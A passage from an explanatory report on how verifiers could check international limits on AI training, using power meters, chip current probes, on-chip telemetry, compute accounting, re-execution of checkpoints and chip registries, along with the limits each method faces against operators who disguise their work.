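The 87% is also an average over runs with randomly chosen rhythms, and the second form was hard to detect only at some rhythms. A certificate has to hold against an operator who knows the test and picks the most favourable conditions, and the probability of detecting such an operator could be well below 87%. The compute penalty, however, applies at every rhythm.

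All the power traces in these tests are synthetic. The training part of the simulation uses published measurements of data centres and chips, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not compared it with real traces. They plan to repeat the study on real multi-chip training with an external meter. Until then, the 1% false-alarm rate applies only to their model of a site, and a verifier would have to recalibrate the threshold at each real site.

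### Other loads with a rhythm

The tracker responds to any strong, slowly drifting rhythm, so an honest site can trigger a false alarm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that are not training, including a scientific program with a training-like cycle, a chip's power controller, and a stream of inference requests that arrives in regular pulses. Even detectors that used much more information about the shape of the signal classified each of the five as training in at least 97% of windows.

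Some of these loads are likely in practice. Large services often dedicate some servers to reading users' prompts, and those servers may run in a regular cycle under sustained demand. Servers that run a model through a long batch of evaluation questions may do the same. The A100 also produces its own line, between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz, whenever its load varies. That line should matter less at a large site, because the controllers on different chips are not synchronised.

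Gravitational-wave researchers handle a similar problem by cataloguing the spectral lines their instruments are known to produce. A verifier could compile such a catalogue for each site, but this would require access to the hardware, and the tracker would be less useful at every frequency listed.

### Equipment that smooths the signal away

The power swings that make training visible also cause problems for the power industry. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey (2025) warned in *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* that loads moving between full power and near idle in fractions of a second could contribute to blackouts. Malik (2026) reports in *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* that the swings are wearing out batteries, generators and cooling systems much sooner than expected. According to 董's *AI数据中心用电新难题*, a Chinese summary of the same reporting,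 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site cracked, and the operator then added batteries to smooth the load.

Operators therefore have good reasons to flatten their power draw even if they have nothing to hide. In August 2025, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA set out several ways to do it in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*. They say power draw swings because the work alternates between computing and communicating, and note that the swings keep getting larger.

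#### Batteries and capacitors

An energy store flattens the draw by charging in the lulls and discharging in the bursts. In the example, each burst draws 5 MW more than the average for 0.7 seconds, so the store has to supply only 3.5 million joules, or about 1 kWh, before it can recharge. The 100 MWh battery considered earlier holds 100,000 times as much, so capacity is not an obstacle. Wear is more of a problem, because the store would cycle 7.8 million times in 90 days.

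Ordinary backup batteries are poorly suited to smoothing power draw. They last only minutes and are not meant for sustained, repeated use, according to *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026), which also describes controlling larger batteries for this purpose as an open challenge. Supercapacitors hold less energy but tolerate extremely frequent cycles (*Grid Integration of AI Data Centers*, 2026). *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes a battery for the slower changes and a supercapacitor for the faster ones.

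The energy store's location matters a lot to a verifier, and manufacturers are moving it into the racks. NVIDIA has built storage into the power supplies of its GB300 racks, and expects this to cut peak grid demand by up to 30%. Capacitors in the supplies charge when the chips draw little power and discharge when they draw a lot, and NVIDIA shows the result as a flat line. Another design, *EasyRider* (2026), spreads millisecond jumps in power over 30 seconds or more, without software changes. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) also puts the filter in the rack instead of relying on campus-wide storage.

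A simple filter with a 30-second time constant would let through about 0.5% of a 1 Hz wave, reducing the 8.5 MW in the example to 45 kW. Weaker smoothing harms detection much less. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, detection fell by at most two percentage points when the power supply path removed half of the swing near the training frequency, but fell to 45–63% when it removed 90–100% of the swing at 1.0–1.2 Hz. They did not simulate an energy store that flattens the whole load, but they expect it would erase the signal.

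The verifier can respond by placing a meter between the energy store and the chips. A meter on the store's own connection also works, because the store has to charge and discharge at the training rhythm to cancel it. If the store is inside the rack, however, the rhythm is visible only inside the rack.

#### Smoothing in software

Meta smooths its power draw without energy storage. While the chips wait for data, a background program runs dummy calculations on them, which can draw up to 800 W per chip. Ardestani and colleagues report that this completely removed the training pulses from the site's power draw and slowed training by less than 3%. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a review, describes software control as a useful first layer of smoothing, but too slow to handle a grid fault.

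The results from Meta and the simulations are hard to reconcile. In the simulations, filling in the lulls did not hide training at any setting tested. Perhaps a small power swing remained at Meta's site that isn't visible in a plot but that a tracker would detect. Settling this would require a fast external meter at such a site.

Software smoothing flattens the chip's own power draw, so even a meter next to the chip doesn't help recover the once-a-second rhythm. The dummy calculations used for smoothing also consume energy and count as operations. If the operator does not declare them accurately, they add to the energy that the verifier cannot explain. On the example site's A100s, an unexplained 50 W per chip was enough to double the strictest bound on hidden compute.

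### From the site to the chip

Meters can also be placed closer to the chips, so that each covers a smaller part of the site. The layout of Meta's site shows how many meters each step inward would take. It has five buildings with four halls each, and every hall has three main switchboards. The switchboards feed power panels rated at up to 197.5 kW, which feed the racks. Each rack of chips holds 36 GB200s, in servers with two chips each.

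| Boundary around each | Meters needed | Chips per meter | What the meter no longer includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main switchboard | 60 | about 1,400 | Other halls and buildings |
| Power panel | at least 760 | about 110 | The building's cooling plant |
| Rack | about 2,300 | 36 | Racks for networking, storage and ordinary processors |
| Server | about 41,500 | 2 | Other servers in the rack |
| Chip | 83,000 | 1 | The server's processors, fans and power conversion |

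The rack, server and chip counts cover only equipment that holds AI chips. The panel count assumes that the panels carry the full 150 MW at their highest rating.

Moving the meters from the switchboards to the power panels is probably the most worthwhile step. Meta plans for each switchboard to supply about 2.7 MW to computing equipment and 0.3 MW to cooling, but the cooling share changes with the weather and can briefly exceed the plan in summer. A panel feeds only the racks, so replacing the 60 switchboard meters with at least 760 panel meters removes most of the uncertainty about how much power goes to computing. Some remains at Meta's site because the panels also feed the air-assisted cooling racks beside each rack of chips.

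Rack meters separate the AI chips' power use from that of everything else in the hall. The verifier can't simply use the readings that the racks' power supplies already provide. At Meta's site, these readings are always too high, to leave a safety margin, and the company corrects them with sensors at the panels. A verifier with its own meters on the racks and the panels could do the same check, because the rack readings should add up to the panel reading, apart from small losses in the cables.

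Even a perfect rack meter cannot remove the ordinary differences in power draw between machines. Meta found considerable power imbalances among similar racks running identical workloads, and the differences across its power network reached 10%. A verifier who expected every rack running the same job to draw the same power would raise many false alarms.

A power reading at the server level still includes a lot of irrelevant draw. Metering an H100 chip's own supply removes roughly 300 W of it.

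#### What chip meters leave uncertain

The headline value of 1.16 for β, the hidden compute that an energy reading can't exclude, came from measurements on individual cards. Metering every chip would therefore only give a verifier the kind of measurements that the calculation already used.

Chip meters do rule out the possibility that unexplained energy at one chip powered hidden work on another. Suppose 53% of the example site's chips run declared work at 79% of their peak speed and the rest are idle, for an average utilisation of 42%. With only a site total, the bound on hidden work is 1.16 times capacity, because any unexplained energy at the busy chips might have powered hidden work on the idle ones. With a meter on each chip, an idle chip could hide work equal to at most 0.26 of its capacity, and a busy chip has time for at most 0.42. The bound for the site falls to 0.34. The improvement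 depends on how the operator spreads the work, and it disappears if every chip runs at 42%.

### A current probe on one chip

A verifier can use much faster instruments close to the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 and took ten million readings per second. They recorded 930 five-second traces covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI conditions, including an idle chip. A classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy when tested on models that were not in its training data.

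This method doesn't depend on many chips working in step. In each training step, the model makes predictions (the forward pass), calculates how to change its weights (the backward pass) and then changes them (the update). Inference has only the forward pass. The update is the easiest part to recognise, probably because the chip is mostly moving data to and from memory and so draws less power.

Ten million readings per second is far more than the task requires. Most of the useful signal from AI work lies below 20,000 Hz, and keeping only one reading in 256 hardly affected the results.

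Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four disguises, each with a detector trained on the other three. The detector caught at least 99% of traces for three of the disguises and between 48% and 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that looks for the short dip in power during an update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%.

### Comparing the chip with its declared work

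A classifier of this kind needs examples of training workloads, and it can fail on a disguise unlike any it has learned from. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a method that needs no such examples. The verifier first records the chip's supply current while the chip does the work that the operator declares. A statistical model then learns what those recordings look like and flags anything different.

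Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of data from one H200, again with a clamp on the power cable. The declared work was inference on a small language model, plus idle time. The check flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. In a continuous test, it found all 188 short episodes of training within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

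The check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. Only 28.5 minutes were declared inference. The check raised no false alarms in that time, which is too short to rule out a true rate as high as 6.3 per hour.

False alarms also add up across chips. One false alarm every 8.8 hours on each of Meta's 83,000 chips would produce more than 9,000 an hour. For the whole site to average one false alarm in 90 days, each chip could average only one in about 20,000 years. A verifier would presumably wait for alarms on many chips at once, since a large run uses thousands together, but no one has tested this with the method.

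#### When the recording is wrong

The check can be no more reliable than its recordings of declared work, and Kimpson separates two kinds of failure. In one, the verifier would know at once that something was wrong. When the recordings left out idle time, for example, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

The other kind is silent. If training takes place while the verifier is making the recordings, the model can learn to classify training as normal. It then misses hidden training and raises no alarm on declared work, so it looks exactly like a working monitor. In one test, detection of the best-hidden run fell to zero when training made up only about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold.

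An innocent mistake had a similar effect. When the recordings used to set the threshold included idle time but the recordings used to fit the model did not, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work.

The verifier can test for silent failure by running known training on the chip and checking that the alarm goes off. This test caught the monitor with the idle-time mistake, which flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. It missed the 5% contamination, because undisguised training still set off the alarm. Kimpson concludes that the verifier has to witness the recordings and that the test cases should resemble the declared work as closely as real hidden work would.

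Recordings also have to span several days, because a check based on recordings from a single session flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days. A commercial site that serves many models would need recordings of all of them, but Kimpson's experiments covered only one small model.

An alarm from this check means the chip did something undeclared, which might have been training, a scientific simulation or an unplanned maintenance job. An alarm from the classifier indicates training specifically, but only for work similar to the examples it learned from.

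### Readings from the chip itself

Every recent NVIDIA chip already measures its own power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data traffic. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine such readings, taken once a second, to separate training from other work. Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop model to the B200.

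The classifier was 98.2% accurate. One reading per second is enough for it, though too slow for the site-level tracker, because the classifier does not depend on a once-a-second rhythm. It can use other signals, such as how memory fills up and how power and memory activity vary together. It also worked on chip types missing from its training data, with accuracy above 99% when it was trained on the other eight types.

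Rahman and Tajdari then alternated between inventing disguises and improving the classifier, for five rounds. In the last round, the evader could see the classifier's inner workings. When tested on disguises from that round that it hadn't learned from, the classifier caught 43–87% of cases, but it caught at least 99.6% of training runs that used several chips.

These readings need no extra hardware and work on every chip at once, so on cost alone they are much better than 83,000 clamps. But the operator controls the chips, and could return false values or replay old ones from permitted work. No improvement to the classifier would reveal it. Rahman and Tajdari therefore list three protections that the chips would need:

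- a way to read the counters that the operator can't tamper with
- a signature on the readings, so that no one can replace or replay them in transit
- proof that the monitoring software is the approved version.

A clamp avoids these requirements because the operator can't change its readings through software, but it needs protections of its own. Gargiulo and Kulp expect it to require physical access to the chips and probably a continuous presence on site. The volume of data is another problem. Kimpson's probe took about 200,000 two-byte readings per second. At that rate, 83,000 chips would produce 33 gigabytes per second, so the verifier would have to process most of it on the spot.

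Operators may object more strongly to what such data can reveal. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of AI models, and to reconstruct users' text. A site meter taking 20 readings per second would expose much less.

### What kind of work, and how much

None of these detectors counts operations. The clamps in both H200 studies respond only to changes in current, not to steady current, so a verifier can't use them to calculate the chip's energy use. The features both studies extract also ignore the signal's overall size. The height of the line in a site's power spectrum depends on the difference between bursts and lulls, which can be the same for efficient and inefficient training.

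Detecting the kind of work can still limit the amount, by limiting how long hidden training can run. If a monitor were certain to catch any training within a day, hidden training at the example site could not exceed one day at peak speed, or $2.7\times10^{24}$ operations. A run of $10^{26}$ operations needs 37 days at that speed. No detector is that reliable, and the limit does not apply to disguised runs that the tracker would never flag.

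A numerical limit is harder to enforce where an agreement permits some training, because small permitted runs and fine-tuning also produce lines. Kimpson and colleagues write that to work out which run produced a line and how large that run is, the verifier would have to go back to total energy, which only weakly bounds how much computation an uncooperative operator could be doing.

Some parts of a training run also do not look like training. In the reinforcement-learning run INTELLECT-2, generating answers took four-fifths of the compute, so a perfect detector of weight updates would flag only the machines that did the other fifth.

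## What must be added to boundary meters to verify a limit on training?

A boundary meter can put an upper bound on the energy available for hidden work, and one that samples quickly can flag some kinds of training. To verify that a country keeps to a limit on training, the verifier also has to know that the country's declarations are true and that no undeclared sites exist. Baker and colleagues divide the task into four claims to verify.

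| Claim | What a boundary meter contributes | What else the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran as declared | Can expose a declaration that needs more energy than the site used | Re-execution of samples |
| The declared work follows the rules | Nothing | Tests of the declared models, data and code |
| Declared sites did no other large-scale work | A limit on the energy available for it | Compute accounting, and inspections for unmetered supplies |
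| No large undeclared sites exist | Almost nothing | A chip registry and custody checks |

To illustrate the entry in the top row, suppose a site declares a training run of $10^{26}$ operations over 90 days. At 1.10 pJ each, the lowest figure for complete 16-bit multiplications on an A100, the operations would take $1.1\times10^{14}$ joules, or an average of 14 MW. If the site averaged only 10 MW, its declaration would be false.

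All four claims have to hold. A state that wants to cheat will do so on the claim the verifier checks least well, so the chance of catching it is roughly that of the weakest check.

Some rules need fewer checks. To verify a cap on the number of chips a country owns, the verifier only has to show that there are no undeclared clusters, because how the chips are used doesn't matter. A complete shutdown is the easiest rule to verify with a meter, though it also stops all the permitted work. Scher and Thiergart note that a site's power draw, together with knowledge of its on-site generators, could show that its chips are off. With a total supply below 0.8 MW, the example site couldn't complete a $10^{26}$ run even in 740 days.

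### Accounting for the chips' time

In compute accounting, the verifier estimates how much the chips were used and asks the operator to explain nearly all of that use with declared work. If the unexplained remainder is too small for a large training run, no such run took place at the site. Baker and colleagues describe three signs of undeclared work: the declared work seems too slow, the chips use more power than the declared work needs, or their physical signature differs from what the verifier expects.

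#### Work that seems too slow

The verifier can count the hours each chip was active with an electricity meter on each server's supply. The declared work explains

$$\text{chip-hours}=\frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per hour}\times u},$$

where $u$ is the highest utilisation that the work could realistically reach. Utilisation can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, and large training runs commonly reach about 50%.

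The example site has 216 million chip-hours in a 90-day window. Suppose the operator declares $9.7\times10^{25}$ operations, which is 40% of the site's capacity. If the verifier sets $u$ at 50%, the declaration accounts for 80% of the hours. The other 43 million chip-hours could have been lost to inefficient software or used for $2.4\times10^{25}$ hidden operations at 50% utilisation. At that rate, the hidden operations would total $2\times10^{26}$ over 740 days, twice the threshold.

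Setting $u$ at 40% would spare honest operators that are inefficient, but an operator that secretly reached 50% could account for every hour and still have a fifth of them free. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating $u$ from similar work on similar clusters, and offering technical help to operators who fall short of it. They acknowledge that this help would transfer technology, which rival states might resist.

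Counting hours gives a tighter limit than the capacity cap used to calculate β. At 40% utilisation, that cap allows hidden 8-bit work of up to 1.2 times the site's 16-bit capacity, while running at the 8-bit peak for a fifth of the hours amounts to only 0.4 times that capacity. The tighter limit holds only if hidden work slows declared work when they share a chip.

#### More power than the work needs

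The power check estimates the number of operations from the chips' energy use and compares it with the declaration. Uncertainty about the energy used per operation limits this check, though re-execution at a known clock speed helps.

Recomputation adds another difficulty. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and calculates them again later. In Scher and Thiergart's example, the declared run is $10^{25}$ operations, but the chips perform $1.5\times10^{25}$. The verifier has to decide how much of this extra work to accept. It could ban recomputation, but that would make honest training substantially less efficient. Inference doesn't normally involve recomputation, so its operations are easier to account for.

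The power check also conflicts with the hours check. To be strict about hours, the verifier assumes that the operator trained in the fastest way, which may involve recomputation, but to be strict about power, it assumes no recomputation. Baker and colleagues conclude that these assumptions are inconsistent for training.

#### An unexpected signature

For the signature check, the verifier needs to know what the declared work looks like on a power meter or other sensor. It can learn this by running the work on similar hardware or, as Scher and Thiergart propose, by recording sensor readings from the operator's chips while an inspector reads the code. The inspector has to return whenever the operator makes major software changes. Kimpson tested a similar idea with a monitor on a single H200.

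This check could compensate for a weakness in the hours check, because a new method that raises utilisation above the verifier's estimate may also change the signature. Baker and colleagues list it as an open problem whether a matching signature guarantees that the work took the declared number of chip-hours.

They expect verification from outside the chips to suit agreements that can tolerate a small fraction of undeclared computation. That fraction becomes more dangerous over time, because developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of a threefold improvement per year. At that rate, an unexplained 5% of the site's capacity could train as capable a model in two years as 45% could today.

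### Re-running samples of the declared work

Compute accounting assumes that the declared work happened. To let a verifier check this, the operator saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at intervals during training, together with the code, the data and everything else needed to repeat the run. The verifier picks some checkpoints at random, continues training from each one, and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. For inference, the verifier repeats a random sample of requests.

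Re-executing a small sample of segments can be enough. If a share $f$ of the declared segments is false and re-execution always exposes a false one, the chance of missing them all in $n$ random checks is $(1-f)^n$. With $f=5\%$, 59 checks reduce that chance to just under 5%. The 5% case is useful because a $10^{26}$ run hidden in every window for 740 days would need about that share of the example site's capacity.

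The amount of computing needed for verification depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. If each segment covers one minute of the whole site's work, 100 A100s could re-run 59 segments in 41 days. If each covers an hour, re-running 59 segments would take 10,000 A100s about 25 days.

Rerunning an honest computation may not give exactly the same result. Computers round off numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the answer, and graphics chips don't always add in the same order. Baker and colleagues think inference can be made exactly repeatable with little overhead by using whole-number arithmetic, recording the random choices and processing the same requests together. For training, the verifier would probably have to allow for small differences. In some experiments, these were small compared with the differences produced by a false declaration.

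A dishonest operator might also construct records that pass the test without having done the work. One defence is to make the starting weights and the order of the data verifiably random, so that the operator can't choose them to suit a false record. Researchers have done only limited testing of such defences, and random ordering does not work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training data. This is a serious gap because generating answers makes up much of some training runs.

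A successful re-run also does not establish how many operations the site originally performed. The verifier has to check separately that the operator has not declared the same work twice or padded it with useless calculations. Baker and colleagues consider the check for padding the hardest.

All this requires computers that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart call such infrastructure "a tall order". In 2024 they estimated that developing re-execution would take one to five years.

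### Inspecting the building and the meters

The heat balance at the example site can reliably detect an unmetered supply only above about 2.5 MW. Inspectors can look for smaller ones by tracing cables and checking generators. In the IAEA's design information verification, inspectors compare a nuclear facility with its plans, starting during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at data centres to rule out hidden rooms full of chips. Inspectors could check the power supply on the same visits.

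The meters need protection too. The verifier could put them in cases that reveal tampering, watch them with cameras and open a random sample for inspection. Cankaya assumes that seals alone won't stop a state, so cameras, sensors or guards would have to watch the verification equipment for as long as it is in use.

### Following the chips

To deal with undeclared sites, Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips instead of searching for data centres. In their example, a training run is spread over 20 sites, each with 5,000 H100s and drawing about 6 MW. Around 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 MW of capacity. Most data-centre power goes to work other than AI, so inspecting every large site would also intrude on many that have no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks.

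The chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make them. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture until destruction. Cameras and hard-to-copy identification numbers would help. Small users might be exempt.

The sampling formula also applies here. Suppose a registry lists 2 million chips, roughly the upper estimate of NVIDIA's H100 shipments in 2024. If 100,000 are missing, 59 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 5,000 are missing, the verifier needs about 1,200 checks for the same chance. Some chips will be missing because of ordinary loss or bad records, so finding a single missing chip would prove little.

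The formula also assumes that every chip is in the registry. The main difficulty is chips sold before tracking began, though inspectors might be able to register many of them later. Chips could also report their own location, which a verifier could check by timing their replies to servers in known places. This requires a secret key inside each chip, and anyone who extracted the key could fake that chip's location.

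Scher and Thiergart also want to monitor data centre construction, but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable against a state.

### How much to rely on sensors

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: sensors, security features inside the chips, network taps, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to cover all four claims, so the sensor layer includes re-execution and chip custody as well as meters.

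If two layers each missed 10% of violations independently, only 1% would escape both. The real figure would probably be higher, because some layers share weak points. Network taps and sensors, for example, both depend on trusted computers and on physical security at the site.

The layers that rely on people need the least new technology. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors and Meta's Llama 3 paper lists 529, so a large secret project could have many potential whistleblowers. But a state might use a small, closely watched team, and Baker and colleagues warn that automating AI research could reduce the number of people involved. They also say the technical layers will probably remain possible to circumvent until research on them makes substantial progress.

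Scher and Thiergart were less confident that power readings can distinguish training from other work. They thought a state could disguise training with a loss of perhaps 20% in speed, which it could easily accept. Later small-scale tests suggest a larger penalty, as the disguises that best evaded the site-level tracker required at least 81% more compute. A state might accept that too, so their doubt remains reasonable.

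Cankaya objects to relying on totals. An agreement might allow only approved models or forbid certain uses, and the number of operations gives little information about whether either rule is being followed. Cankaya therefore wants every pass of data through a model to be identified from network records that the verifier can test by recomputation. The argument is good when an agreement has rules of that kind. For a numerical limit on training, however, the total matters, and Cankaya's design includes resource accounting as a supporting measure.

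The design also aims to deter cheating rather than make it impossible. The chance of getting caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, must exceed the expected gain to deter a state that has to stay undetected. This works only if the verifier can tell cheating from a malfunction. An operator has little to fear if it can blame every discrepancy on a faulty meter, but treating every fault as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya proposes that both sides agree in advance on a series of increasingly thorough investigations, but leaves the details open.

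### Protecting the operator's secrets

A 90-day energy total reveals little more than how busy the site was, but fast readings from a single chip can expose parts of a model. The operator may also fear that the verifier's device hides a transmitter or could be used for sabotage.

Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple, public sensor design and use it everywhere. The operator could scan the sensors and take a random sample apart. The sensors would have no internet connection, and inspectors would read their records on site under the operator's supervision, as the IAEA does at nuclear facilities. A verifier can also limit what it collects. To count chip-hours, for instance, it needs to know when each server was active, not every fluctuation in its current.

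Re-execution requires far more sensitive material, including the model and its code. Baker and colleagues describe a small cluster in which the verifier supplies and runs the chips, while the operator controls the room around them. The operator blocks unauthorised signals and stops anyone from leaving with data, so that only an agreed result comes out. If each of 59 checks produces a pass or a fail, the verifier learns 59 bits, compared with about 6.5 trillion bits in a copy of Llama 3.1 405B.

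Storing customers' requests for later checks raises a separate privacy problem, because the requests may contain medical or classified information. The operator could delete them after a few days, or large customers could keep their own records. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data for a month adds only around 0.01% to the cost of processing it.

### Energy reports that governments already collect

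Governments are starting to collect energy data from data centres, though they are doing so for planning and statistics. On 27 November 2026 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed an annual survey of every data centre designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects 1,400 responses, each taking just under nine hours to prepare, and would publish the results only in aggregate. The notice does not specify the questions or whether answering would be compulsory.

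Earlier pilots suggest what the mandatory national survey is likely to cover. In March, EIA (2026) announced voluntary pilots covering energy sources, electricity consumption and site characteristics, among other topics. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office, the head of EIA wrote that the pilots would also cover on-site generation and would lead to the national survey. Answers about generators would help a verifier draw up its list of ports.

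The European Union's rules come closer to a boundary balance. Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, as the European Commission adopted it in March 2024, requires data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report annually on their energy use, the waste heat they reuse, and their incoming and outgoing data traffic. Because data centres report only the heat they reuse, a site that releases all its heat into the air would report zero, and a verifier couldn't use that figure to check the electricity total.

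An annual total is also too coarse to reveal a hidden run. The example site uses 438 GWh a year. At 2.53 pJ per operation, the figure for realistic AI work on an A100, a $10^{26}$ run would use 70 GWh, or 16% of the year's total. At 0.51 pJ, it would use 14 GWh, or 3%. Changes in demand or weather could easily cause a 3% difference. The EU AI Act uses a lower threshold, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, *Training Compute Thresholds*). A run of that size would use between 0.3% and 1.6% of the site's annual energy.

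The reports also arrive late. The US survey would collect data for the previous year, while the example site could finish a $10^{26}$ run in 37 days at peak speed. Operators supply the figures themselves, so a dishonest one could leave out an unmetered generator or report a false total.

Electricity companies could partly check what operators report. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, US federal regulators have approved a proposal that requires utilities to register customers using 50 MW or more. The example site would just meet that threshold, but a cluster of 5,000 H100s would fall below it because it uses only about 6 MW.
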